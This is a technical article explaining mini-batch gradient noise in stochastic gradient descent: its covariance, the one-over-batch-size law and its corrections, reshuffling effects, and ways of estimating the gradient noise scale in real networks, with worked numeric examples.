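# Mini-batch gradient noise in SGD: its covariance, its scaling with batch size, and its effect on training

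## Mini-batch training and the terms needed to describe its noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic algorithm for training neural networks and many simpler statistical models. It adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps that tend to reduce the error on a set of training examples. Computing the exact direction for a step would take a pass through the entire training set, so SGD estimates the direction from a small random sample, called a mini-batch. The estimate varies from sample to sample, and its error is called mini-batch gradient noise. The covariance matrix of this noise describes how large the error is and in which directions it is largest.

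### The loss and its gradient

A model turns an input x into a prediction ŷ by means of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector w. A loss function scores one prediction against the correct answer y, also called the label. Training looks for parameters that make the average score over all N training examples small:

L(w) = (ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓ_N(w)) / N,

where ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i.

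Most of what follows uses one of two loss functions. When the model predicts a quantity, such as a house price, the usual loss is the squared error, ½(ŷ − y)², where the ½ cancels the 2 that appears when we differentiate. When the model predicts one of several classes, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. This loss is 0.11 when p = 0.9, 0.69 when p = 0.5, and 4.6 when p = 0.01.

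The gradient of the loss is the vector of its partial derivatives, one for each parameter. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Because the loss L is an average over examples, its gradient G, called the full gradient, is the average of the gradients for each example.

A case small enough to work by hand is a straight line, ŷ = ax + b, with two parameters and four training examples. For the squared error, the gradient on one example is (ŷ − y) times the vector (x, 1). With both parameters at zero every prediction is zero, and the gradients are these:

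| Example | x | y | Gradient (a, b) | Deviation from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | (−14, −7) | (−3, −3) |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | (−8, −1) | (3, 3) |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | (−12, −3) | (−1, 1) |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | (−10, −5) | (1, −1) |
| Average | | | (−11, −4) | (0, 0) |

All four examples agree that a and b should increase. They disagree about how much, and about the ratio between the two.

### The SGD update

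Ordinary gradient descent multiplies the full gradient by the learning rate, η, and subtracts the result from the parameters. With η = 0.01, the first step moves (a, b) from (0, 0) to (0.11, 0.04), and the average loss falls from 10.5 to about 9.3.

SGD puts an estimate in place of G. At each step it draws B examples at random, averages their gradients to get g, and applies

w ← w − ηg.

With a batch size of B = 2, drawing examples 1 and 3 gives g = (−13, −5), while drawing examples 2 and 4 gives (−9, −3). Neither equals G, but the average of g over all six possible pairs does. This makes g an unbiased estimate of G, meaning that its errors average to zero over all possible draws.

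An epoch processes as many examples as the training set contains, so a training set of N examples gives N/B updates per epoch. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of training the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on 1.28 million ImageNet images for 90 epochs. With batches of 256, this takes 450,000 updates. The same number of full-gradient steps would take 5,000 times as much computation.

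Full gradients also waste computation when examples resemble one another. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, imagine a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. A full gradient then takes ten times as much computation as on the smaller set but contains no extra information, whereas SGD does the same work as before. Batches of one example, however, leave most of a modern processor idle. Dive into Deep Learning's *Minibatch Stochastic Gradient Descent* notes that 16 servers with 8 graphics processors each need a batch of at least 128 to give every processor one image.

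The idea behind the update predates neural-network training. *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) gives a rule for finding the level x at which the expected outcome of an experiment equals a target α, when each trial returns only a noisy outcome y. The rule moves x by a small multiple of α − y after each trial, and the multiples shrink over time, for instance as 1/n at the nth trial. If the noisy outcome is a gradient and the target is zero, the rule becomes SGD. Robbins and Monro also allowed y to be replaced by the mean of r observations at the same level, which corresponds to averaging gradients over a mini-batch.

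Two modifications of the update are common. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) counts the first, momentum, among the foundations of modern optimisers. Momentum replaces g with a running average m, updated at each step by m ← βm + (1 − β)g for some β between 0 and 1. The second, Adam, also keeps such an average, and divides each parameter's step by the recent root-mean-square size of that parameter's gradient.

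### Variance and covariance

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. In the table, the first gradient component deviates from its mean by −3, 3, −1 and 1, so its variance is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5. The variance of the second component is also 5.

Those two numbers don't capture the components' tendency to deviate in the same direction. When one example's gradient is too low in a, it is often too low in b as well. The covariance of two components is the average product of their deviations, here (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. The per-example gradient covariance, Σ, is the matrix with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. For these four gradients, its rows are (5, 4) and (4, 5).

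Σ describes the shape of the cloud that the four gradients form when plotted as points in a plane. The cloud is centered at (−11, −4) and stretched along the rising diagonal. Multiplying Σ by the vector (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which is the same vector made nine times longer. A direction that a matrix scales without turning is an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvectors are the axes of the cloud and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. The other axis here is (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. The typical spread along an axis is the square root of the variance, so this cloud is three times as long as it is wide.

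The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues: 5 + 5 = 9 + 1 = 10. For a covariance matrix, the trace is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is the natural measure of total noise. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) calls it the variance of the random vector. The trace does not capture the noise's shape, however. A round cloud with variance 5 in every direction has the same trace as this elongated one, but SGD may behave quite differently under the two.

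Mini-batch gradients also vary around G, and their covariance matrix is the mini-batch noise covariance, C. For independent draws, C is Σ divided by B, so a larger batch reduces the spread of the gradients without changing its shape.

For a model with d parameters, Σ has d² entries, so it is small enough to write out when there are only two parameters. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, small by present standards, had about 60 million parameters according to Bottou and colleagues, so its Σ would have about 3.6 quadrillion entries. Studies of real networks therefore work with summaries of Σ, such as its trace or a few leading eigenvectors.

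### Curvature, sharpness and valleys

The effect of noise on training depends on the shape of the loss around the current parameters. For example, if noise moves a single parameter x a distance of 1 from the minimum, it raises the loss by 10 in a narrow valley where the loss is 10x², but by only 0.1 in a wide valley where the loss is 0.1x². The second derivative measures this difference in shape, and is 20 in the narrow valley and 0.2 in the wide one.

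With several parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian H. Its eigenvalues are the second derivatives in the directions of its eigenvectors. In the line-fitting example, H has rows (22, 4) and (4, 1), with eigenvalues of about 22.7 and 0.26. The steep direction, which has the larger eigenvalue, is mostly a change in the slope a, since a small change in slope moves the prediction at x = 8 a long way. The shallow direction is mostly a change in the intercept b. Even in this small problem, the loss surface is a valley about 86 times more curved across than along.

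Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the full training loss, which is 22.7 in the line-fitting example. It limits the learning rate η even when there is no noise. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain the limit with the one-parameter loss ½Sx². A gradient step turns x into (1 − ηS)x. If S exceeds 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step, and the loss rises. In the line-fitting example the limit on η is 2/22.7, about 0.088, and a single full-gradient step with η = 0.1 raises the loss from 10.5 to 11.95.

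For a line fit with squared error, H is the same for all parameter values. In a neural network, H changes with the parameters, so a quadratic surface approximates the loss only locally.

The Hessian also classifies the points where the full gradient is zero. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that such a point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive and a saddle point if some are positive and some negative. At a saddle point, the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, like a mountain pass. If some eigenvalues are zero, the Hessian can be insufficient to classify the point. Zero eigenvalues matter for large networks, which can have whole surfaces of equally good minima instead of isolated ones.

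A valley need not have a lowest point nearby. Lu and colleagues' simplest example is the loss ½γx₁² − x₂, which has steep walls in the x₁ direction and a floor that slopes steadily downhill as x₂ grows. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, conjecture that the loss in language-model training has this general form, with a "river" winding between steep hillsides. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a version, c(y) + ½a(y)x², in which the steepness of the walls varies along the floor, so the valley can widen or narrow as training proceeds. Choosing the learning rate η in such a landscape is a compromise, because a large η makes faster progress along the floor but throws the parameters further up the walls.

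### Training error, test error and interpolation

The aim of training is to predict well on new examples, and a low training loss does not guarantee this. Bottou and colleagues describe a predictor that memorises every training example and answers arbitrarily on everything else, so it makes no training errors but is useless. Practitioners therefore set some examples aside. They use a validation set to choose between candidate models and a test set, which plays no part in training or selection, to measure the test error. A model generalises well if its test error is low.

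A model interpolates its training data when it fits every example exactly. Formally, Garrigos and Gower require a single setting of the parameters that minimises the loss on all the examples at once. The four examples above cannot be interpolated, because no line passes through both (2, 7) and (2, 5). The lowest average loss is 0.42, at a = −0.83 and b = 7.33. The four gradients cancel there, but none of them is zero. A mini-batch that contains only some of the examples therefore still produces a step, and SGD keeps moving after it reaches the minimum. If interpolation held, every single-example gradient would be zero at the minimum, and so would the noise.

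Models with more parameters than examples can often interpolate under the squared error. Under cross-entropy, however, the loss −log p is zero only at p = 1, which the usual classifiers approach but never reach with finite parameters. A network can therefore classify every training example correctly and still have nonzero gradients and gradient noise.

Garrigos and Gower use "gradient noise" only for the variance at a minimum, which measures how far a problem is from interpolation. Neural network researchers mostly use the term for the deviation from G at any stage of training, which is the meaning used here.

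### What the covariance is for

A step based on one example is more reliable far from the minimum than near it. At the starting point of the line-fitting example, the full gradient has length 11.7 and the gradient of one example typically differs from it by about 3.2, the square root of the trace of Σ, so any example is a good enough guide. At the minimum the full gradient is zero but the trace is still 8.8, so a step based on one example is entirely noise. Bottou and colleagues describe the transition with a one-parameter problem in which each example's loss is a parabola and the lowest points are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Far to the left of −1, every parabola slopes the same way. Between −1 and 1, some slope up and others slope down, and they call this range a "region of confusion".

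This affects the choice of batch size, because doubling B doubles the computation in each step. Early in training, when the gradients of different examples largely point the same way, the extra examples may add little. Later, training may need them to make progress rather than drift. Someone with a fixed budget or deadline needs to know roughly the batch size beyond which extra examples aren't worth the computation, and the obvious first step is to estimate the noise relative to the gradient.

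The hardest question is which minimum SGD will reach when a network has many with nearly the same training loss, because the loss alone does not determine this. Noise that is strong across a narrow valley might push the parameters out of it, and noise that varies from place to place might make them drift along a surface of equally good minima. The minimum reached would then depend on the batch size and learning rate as well as the data. How much this matters in practice depends partly on whether wide minima generalise better than narrow ones, which is disputed.

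## Deriving the noise covariance and its one-over-batch-size law

The proof that C = Σ/B for independent draws takes only a few lines, but it relies on assumptions about how examples enter the batch and what each example contributes. When one of those assumptions fails, the same algebra usually shows whether the noise will be larger or smaller than Σ/B.

### Independent draws

Write gᵢ for the gradient on example i and dᵢ = gᵢ − G for its deviation from the full gradient. The deviations average to zero over the training set. The matrix dᵢdᵢᵀ holds the products of every pair of components of dᵢ, and the per-example gradient covariance Σ is the average of these matrices:

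Σ = (d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + … + d_N d_Nᵀ) / N.

Now draw B examples independently, returning each one to the pool before drawing the next. Let e₁, …, e_B be the deviations of the examples in the order of the draws. The error of the mini-batch gradient is

g − G = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_B) / B.

The mini-batch noise covariance C is the expected value, written E, of this error times its own transpose. Multiplying out gives

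C = (1/B²) × the sum of E[eⱼeₖᵀ] over all j and k from 1 to B.

The sum has B² terms. In B of them j equals k, so the term is the covariance of a single draw, which is Σ. In the other B(B − 1) terms, eⱼ and eₖ come from different draws. Because the draws are independent, the expected product is the product of the expected values, and both of those are zero. The cross terms vanish, leaving

C = BΣ/B² = Σ/B.

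Four gradients in two dimensions make a convenient check. Their mean is (1, 1).

| Example | Gradient | Deviation | Squared length of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| 4 | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 4 |

The rows of Σ are (2.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and its trace is 3, the average of the last column. For two independent draws, C has rows (1.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), and its trace is 1.5.

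### Drawing without replacement

Training code usually fills a batch with distinct examples. The terms with j = k are still Σ, but the cross terms no longer vanish. Suppose one draw has deviation dᵢ. Any other draw in the batch is equally likely to be any of the remaining N − 1 examples. Since all N deviations sum to zero, the remaining ones sum to −dᵢ and average −dᵢ/(N − 1). Each cross term is therefore −Σ/(N − 1), and

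C = [BΣ − B(B − 1)Σ/(N − 1)] / B² = (Σ/B) × (N − B)/(N − 1).

With N = 4 and B = 2 the extra factor is 2/3, so the trace should fall from 1.5 to 1. There are only six possible batches to check:

| Batch | Mini-batch gradient | Error | Squared length of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1, 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| 1, 4 | (2.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 2.5 |
| 2, 3 | (−0.5, 1.5) | (−1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |
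| 2, 4 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 3, 4 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The last column sums to 6, so its average is 1. Drawing with replacement gives 1.5 instead, because the same example can come up twice, and then the second draw cancels none of the first one's error.

At B = 3 the trace is 1 with replacement and 1/3 without it. At B = 4 it is 0.75 with replacement and zero without it, because the only possible batch then contains all four examples and its average gradient is G.

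The two formulas agree when B = 1 or when N is much larger than B, as *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) notes. The correction lowers the variance by 0.02% for a batch of 256 from 1.28 million ImageNet images, and by 10% for a batch of 5,000 from a training set of 50,000.

Some authors divide by N − 1 instead of N when they compute the covariance of the examples, and the correction then becomes 1 − B/N. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) multiplies this correction by 1/B and writes the result as 1/B − 1/N. Using that factor with the Σ defined here, which divides by N, would wrongly give a trace of 0.75 in the example instead of 1.

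The other convention concerns the meaning of "with replacement". *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) uses the term for including each example in the batch independently with probability B/N. The number of examples then varies from batch to batch while the divisor stays at B, so the full gradient contributes noise. The covariance is (1/B − 1/N) times the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, without subtracting the mean, and its trace in the example is 1.25.

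### Noise around the training set or around the population

A batch of all N examples has no sampling noise, but the training set is itself a sample from a larger population. In *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026) separate these two sources of randomness. For a fixed training set, they prove the without-replacement formula above. When the training set is also random, they show that the covariance is exactly Σ/B, where Σ is now defined over the population, even though the batch contains no repeats.

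On average, the choice of batch contributes (1/B − 1/N)Σ to the covariance and the choice of training set contributes Σ/N, for a total of Σ/B. When B = N, the batch gradient equals the training-set gradient, which still differs from the population gradient by an error with covariance Σ/N. The corrected formula therefore suits a run that reuses its training set for many epochs, while plain 1/B suits a run that receives fresh data at each step.

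Zantedeschi and Muthuraman checked the law numerically on 50,000 simulated observations. They generated the data from a probit model and fitted a logistic model, so the result could not depend on the fitted model being correct. The covariance of 800 mini-batch gradients with B = 256 differed from the prediction by about 5%, roughly the sampling error expected from 800 gradients. The finite-training-set correction is only 0.5% at that batch size, so the experiment supports the 1/B law but cannot distinguish it from the corrected version.

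Neither proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian. But both describe one mini-batch gradient at fixed parameter values, and the paper's later results about whole training paths assume fresh data. For dependent examples, the paper only simulates the effect of multiplying the covariance by an assumed factor 1 + ε. The simulation does not show how large ε would be for real data, and a single factor cannot represent dependence that changes the shape of the noise.

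### Typical size, and sums instead of averages

The typical length of the error, the square root of the trace of C, falls as 1/√B, so halving it takes four times as many examples. In the four-gradient example it is 1.73 for one draw, 0.87 for four independent draws and 0.43 for sixteen. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, also state the law in terms of size instead of variance. They write the mini-batch gradient as the full gradient plus σz, where z has covariance Σ and σ is proportional to 1/√B.

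Some training code adds the losses in a batch instead of averaging them. The gradient is then Bg, with mean BG and covariance B²C = BΣ, so its noise grows with the batch size. The signal grows faster, and the ratio of noise to signal is the same as it is for the average. For plain SGD, switching from an average to a sum has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by B.

The batch size needed to distinguish the expected gradient from noise can differ greatly between parameters of one model. *Ember* (2026) analyses the rows of a language model's embedding table, each of which belongs to one token and receives a gradient only where that token occurs. Suppose a token occurs at a fraction p of positions and contributes the same gradient μ each time. Averaged over B independent positions, its row has expected gradient pμ and noise covariance p(1 − p)μμᵀ/B, which comes entirely from chance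 variation in the token's count. For a token that occurs once in 10,000 positions, the noise's standard deviation is larger than the expected gradient until the batch contains about 10,000 positions.

Sequences of unequal length complicate the choice of average. *What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts averaging over all tokens in a batch with averaging within each sequence first. If one response has 10 tokens and another has 90, the first method weights them 10% and 90%, while the second weights them 50% each. The two methods estimate different gradients, so comparing only their variances can be misleading.

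He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, analyse this choice for reinforcement learning in which a program checks a language model's answers. They assume that a response's summed gradient has a variance proportional to the response's length and an expected value independent of it. Under those assumptions, token averaging gives the 10- and 90-token pair about a third of the noise variance that sequence averaging does. But it reduces the signal by a larger factor than the typical error, so the typical error relative to the signal is about 1.7 times as large. The assumption about the expected value is doubtful where long and short responses differ in content.

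### Tokens from the same document

A batch of B sequences with T tokens each contains BT token losses. The variance of the batch gradient would fall as 1/(BT) if the token gradients were independent, but tokens in one document share a topic and style, so their gradients may have a part in common. *LESS* (2024), on selecting data for fine-tuning, considers a simple model in which each token's gradient is a sequence-level gradient plus independent noise. In this model, a longer sequence averages away the token noise but leaves the sequence-level part.

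If the sequence-level part accounts for a share ρ of the variance of a token's gradient, averaging T tokens from one sequence gives 1 + (T − 1)ρ times the variance of averaging T independent tokens. Even with ρ = 0.01, the factor is about 11 for T = 1,000, so averaging the 1,000 tokens reduces the variance only as much as averaging 91 independent ones. The noise covariance still scales as one over the number of sequences, provided the sequences are independent. When they are not, *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) replaces the number of sequences with a smaller or larger "effective sample size", but it assumes this adjustment and does not measure it.

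Measurements so far suggest that this correlation is weak, at least in two settings. Islamov, Machacek and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods*, trained a language model with 124 million parameters and fitted power laws to the variance of its mini-batch gradients. The variance fell with the batch size to the power 0.9 and with the sequence length to the power 1.1, so doubling the batch left about 54% of the variance and doubling the length about 47%. A strong shared component would have made the benefit of longer sequences level off. However, longer sequences also give the model more context, which changes the gradient that the batch estimates, so the test does not isolate the correlation. The variance estimates at large batch sizes also rest on few samples, because the researchers fixed the total at 32,768 sequences, which yields 64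 gradients at B = 512.

He and colleagues generated 128 responses to one mathematics question with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. For the last layer's attention weights, the squared deviation of a response's summed gradient grew roughly in proportion to the response's length. Independent token gradients would produce this linear growth, but the growth would be quadratic if a component shared among the tokens dominated.

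### Stratified batches

Dependence can also lower the noise. A stratified batch contains a fixed number of examples from each of several groups, such as the classes in an image dataset. This removes the variation from over- or under-representing a group and leaves only the variation within groups.

The gain from stratification depends on the grouping. If the four gradients are split into {1, 4} and {2, 3} and one is drawn from each group, the possible batches are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}. Their average squared error is 0.25, a quarter of that for an unrestricted pair of distinct examples. With the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the average squared error is 1.5, which is worse than without stratification. Both of these groups have mean (1, 1), so balancing them removes no error, and drawing one gradient from each excludes {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the two pairs whose errors cancel.

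Zantedeschi and Muthuraman recommend judging stratification by its effect on the whole covariance matrix, since a method may reduce noise in some directions more than in others. Stratification also needs correct weights. If the groups differ in size and the batch takes equal numbers from each without reweighting, the average of g no longer equals G.

### Batch normalisation and shared baselines

The derivation assumes that each example's gradient does not depend on the other examples in the batch. Batch normalisation, a layer common in image-recognition networks, breaks this assumption. It subtracts from each internal value that value's mean over the mini-batch, then divides by its standard deviation over the same mini-batch. The loss on one example then depends on the other examples in the mini-batch, so there is no fixed list of gradients g₁, …, g_N to sample from.

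The effect is clearest in very small batches. In a layer that produces one value per example, a batch of one always normalises to zero. A batch of two different values normalises to essentially +1 and −1, however far apart the originals were. Changing B therefore changes the function the network computes during training, which changes both the expected gradient and the noise. As a result, dividing a covariance measured at one batch size by the ratio of batch sizes won't reliably predict the covariance at another.

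Some reinforcement-learning methods create a similar dependence by sampling a group of K responses to the same question and subtracting the group's mean reward from each response's reward. He and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the gradients in a group dependent, but argue that the effect fades as the group mean approaches the true expected reward. In the simplest case, the subtraction multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/K, because each response's own reward is part of the mean. This removes half of the expected gradient for a group of 2 but only a sixteenth for a group of 16.

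### Reshuffling correlates the steps

Most training code shuffles the training set at the start of each epoch and then works through it in consecutive batches. Each batch on its own is a random sample without replacement, so the formula for C is unchanged, but the errors of successive batches are no longer independent.

In the four-gradient example with B = 2, an epoch has two batches. If the first is {1, 4}, with error (1.5, −0.5), the second must be {2, 3}, with error (−1.5, 0.5). As long as the parameters stay put, the second error always cancels the first. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the general result. With M = N/B batches per epoch, the errors sum to zero over the epoch, so any two different batches within it have covariance −C/(M − 1). Two steps that are h apart fall in the same epoch with probability (M − h)/M, which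 makes their average covariance

−C × (M − h) / (M(M − 1)), for h from 1 to M.

They tested this on LeNet, a small image-recognition network, with M = 1,000. The predicted correlation between two steps is only about a thousandth, so they averaged over 20,000 steps and 5,000 directions to detect it. The measurements closely followed the formula, even though the parameters moved slightly during each epoch.

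A correlation of a thousandth has a large total effect because each batch's error is correlated with those of 999 others. Over an epoch at fixed parameters, the sum of independent errors would have covariance MC, whereas reshuffled errors sum to zero. The difference matters most in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because a random displacement there lasts for epochs, long enough for later batches to cancel it. In a steep direction, the gradient undoes the displacement within a few steps. Kühn and Rosenow calculated that, for the 5,000 directions they examined, the cancellation reduces the loss due to parameter fluctuations by 62% compared with a theory that gives every direction the same variance.

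Reshuffling also improves the convergence guarantee when the learning rate η is small enough. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, considers convex losses, which have no separate valleys, and batches of one example. If κ is an upper bound on the curvature of each example's loss, reshuffling multiplies the noise term in the guarantee by the smaller of 1 and ηNκ, ignoring constant factors. The improvement applies only when η is below 1/(Nκ), which is 0.00002 for 50,000 examples and κ = 1. At larger learning rates, Liu proves the same guarantee for reshuffling as for independent draws, again ignoring constant factors.

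### The law holds at fixed parameters

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, write the noise as the product of a matrix whose columns are the N per-example gradients and a random vector that records which examples are in the batch. The 1/B law comes from the covariance of the random vector, which depends only on N, B and the sampling method. The matrix of gradients depends on the parameters, so Σ does too.

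Two runs with different batch sizes soon reach different parameters, and their noise covariances then need not differ by the ratio of their batch sizes. In the line-fitting problem of the previous section, the trace of Σ was 10 at the starting point and 8.8 at the minimum. If a run with B = 1 is still near the start when a run with B = 2 is near the minimum, their noise traces are about 10 and 4.4, a ratio of 2.3 instead of 2. The gap can be much larger for a model that interpolates its training data, because Σ shrinks to zero as the model approaches a perfect fit.

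Σ changes more during some training runs than others. In Islamov and colleagues' language model, the variance stabilized after a short early phase. McCandlish and colleagues found that the gradient noise scale, which is the trace of Σ divided by the squared length of G, rose as the loss fell. These findings are compatible because the ratio can rise when G shrinks and Σ stays the same. Testing the 1/B law requires freezing the parameters at one checkpoint and drawing batches of several sizes there.

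## Measuring the noise in a real network

For a language model with 111 million parameters, Σ would fill 49 petabytes at four bytes per entry. It would be as hard to estimate as to store, because a covariance matrix computed from n gradients has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. An estimate from 1,000 gradients would show zero variance in almost all of the 111 million dimensions. Summaries of Σ avoid both problems.

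### What to measure instead of the matrix

The most common summary of Σ is its trace, which can also be computed over the parameters of a single layer. The full diagonal of Σ gives the variance for each parameter and takes no more memory to store than the model itself.

Another option is to measure the variance along a chosen direction. For a vector v of length 1, this is vᵀΣv, the variance of v·gᵢ across examples. The four gradients of the previous section, (2, 0), (0, 2), (−1, 1) and (3, 1), have mean (1, 1). Along the mean, the values of v·gᵢ are 1.41, 1.41, 0 and 2.83, and their variance is 1. The variance at right angles to the mean is 2, and the two variances add up to the trace of Σ, which is 3.

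### The gradient noise scale

A trace of 3 is a lot of noise if G is short and very little if G is long. The gradient noise scale expresses the noise relative to the signal:

noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|².

The expected squared error of a mini-batch gradient is tr(Σ)/B. Its ratio to |G|² is the noise scale divided by B, so the error equals |G|² when B equals the noise scale. For the four gradients, |G|² is 2 and the noise scale is 1.5. In the line-fitting problem of the first section, the noise scale is 10/137, or about 0.07, at the starting point. It grows without limit near the minimum because G approaches zero there while Σ does not.

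McCandlish and colleagues introduced this ratio as a simpler version of a ratio that weights both noise and signal by the Hessian. It may not predict the critical batch size, because the link between the two rests on what Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, call strong assumptions. For optimisers that do not follow the plain gradient, Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, measure noise and signal with non-Euclidean norms.

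### Estimating it from two batch sizes

Neither tr(Σ) nor |G|² is directly visible during training, because every gradient comes from a batch. The squared length of a mini-batch gradient mixes the two. Write g = G + e, where e is the sampling error. Then

|g|² = |G|² + 2G·e + |e|².

The middle term averages to zero because e does, and the last term averages to the trace of C, which is tr(Σ)/B for independent draws. Therefore

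E|g|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B.

Measuring this at a small batch size s and a large one b gives two equations in two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other removes |G|². Multiplying each by its batch size before subtracting removes the trace. The results are

tr(Σ) ≈ (|g_s|² − |g_b|²) / (1/s − 1/b),

|G|² ≈ (b|g_b|² − s|g_s|²) / (b − s).

The four gradients have squared lengths 4, 4, 2 and 10, so the average at B = 1 is 5. At B = 2, with independent draws, the expected squared length is 2 + 3/2 = 3.5. The first formula gives (5 − 3.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 and the second gives (2 × 3.5 − 5)/(2 − 1) = 2, so the noise scale is 3/2 = 1.5, the correct value.

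The formulas are exact for expected values, but estimates from individual batches can be far off:

| Examples drawn | Average squared length at B = 1 | Squared length at B = 2 | Estimated trace | Estimated squared signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 7 | 6.5 | 1 | 6 |
| 1, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 5 | −2 |

The estimate of |G|² is the difference between two noisy numbers, so it can be negative even though |G|² cannot. This problem is worst when the batches are much smaller than the noise scale. With batch sizes of 128 and 1,024 and a noise scale of 1,000, a 5% error in the squared length of the large-batch gradient shifts the estimate of |G|² by 11%. With a noise scale of 10,000, the same error shifts it by 62%. Averaging over many batches gives usable estimates.

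### Why data-parallel training supplies both sizes

In data-parallel training, several processors hold copies of the model, and each computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The processors then average their gradients and all apply the same update. With 8 processors and a global batch of 1,024, each local gradient comes from 128 examples. McCandlish and colleagues point out that measuring the squared length of the gradient before and after averaging gives |g_s|² and |g_b|². The only extra work is computing these lengths, which takes far less time than computing the gradients.

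If a single processor splits a large batch into pieces that fit in memory and adds up their gradients, those pieces can serve as the small batches. With one processor or several, the hardware setup fixes the small batch size s, which determines the precision of the estimate. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, simulated gradients with a true noise scale of 1 and varied both batch sizes. For the same number of examples processed, the large batch size b made no difference to the standard error, but a smaller s always lowered it, so the best small batch is a single example.

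### Gradient lengths for single examples

Ordinary training code never produces the gradient of a single example, because it sums over the batch while computing the weight gradient. Running the examples one at a time would work but be slow. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) gives a way to compute the length of every example's gradient without forming the gradients themselves.

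Suppose a layer multiplies an input x by a weight matrix, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights contains every product of an entry of x with an entry of δ, so its squared length is |x|²|δ|². With x = (1, 2) and δ = (3, 0, 4), the six products are 3, 0, 4, 6, 0 and 8. Their squares sum to 125, which is 5 × 25. Training already computes x and δ, so the squared length can be calculated without forming the products.

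In a language model, one example is a sequence of T tokens, and its weight gradient is a sum of T such products. The squared length then involves every pair of tokens:

the sum of (x_t·x_u)(δ_t·δ_u) over all t and u from 1 to T.

The work grows as T². Gray and colleagues instead form each sequence's weight gradient, record its squared length, and sum over sequences to get the gradient that training needs anyway. The extra arithmetic does not depend on T. By their formulas, for a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, their method takes fewer operations once a sequence exceeds about 25 tokens. But it moves one full-sized matrix per sequence through memory, so it moves less data only above about 1,090 tokens. *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime* (2025) avoids the full-sized matrices by keeping each gradient as its two thin factors, the layer's inputs and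 the arriving error signals.

Gradient lengths are not enough to measure the whole diagonal of Σ, which holds a variance for every parameter. *ZEMA* (Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz, 2026) needed these variances at every step because its optimiser takes smaller steps where gradients differ in sign across the batch. On a 162-million-parameter language model, a direct implementation took 1.59 times as long per step as AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. *ZEMA* reduced this to 1.046 times, mainly by computing the variance separately within each processor's share of the batch and by squaring each sequence's gradient before it left the processor's fastest memory.

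They also tried estimating the variances from only part of each batch. If the gradients are roughly Gaussian, a standard deviation estimated from k examples has a relative error of about 1/√(2(k − 1)), which is 4% for 256 examples, 13% for 32 and 27% for 8. Using 8 of the 256 sequences left the final model about as good as before, and it was worse only with 4. This result, from one run per setting, shows that the optimiser can work with rough estimates of the variances. Measuring the variances accurately would take more examples.

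### The normalisation-layer shortcut

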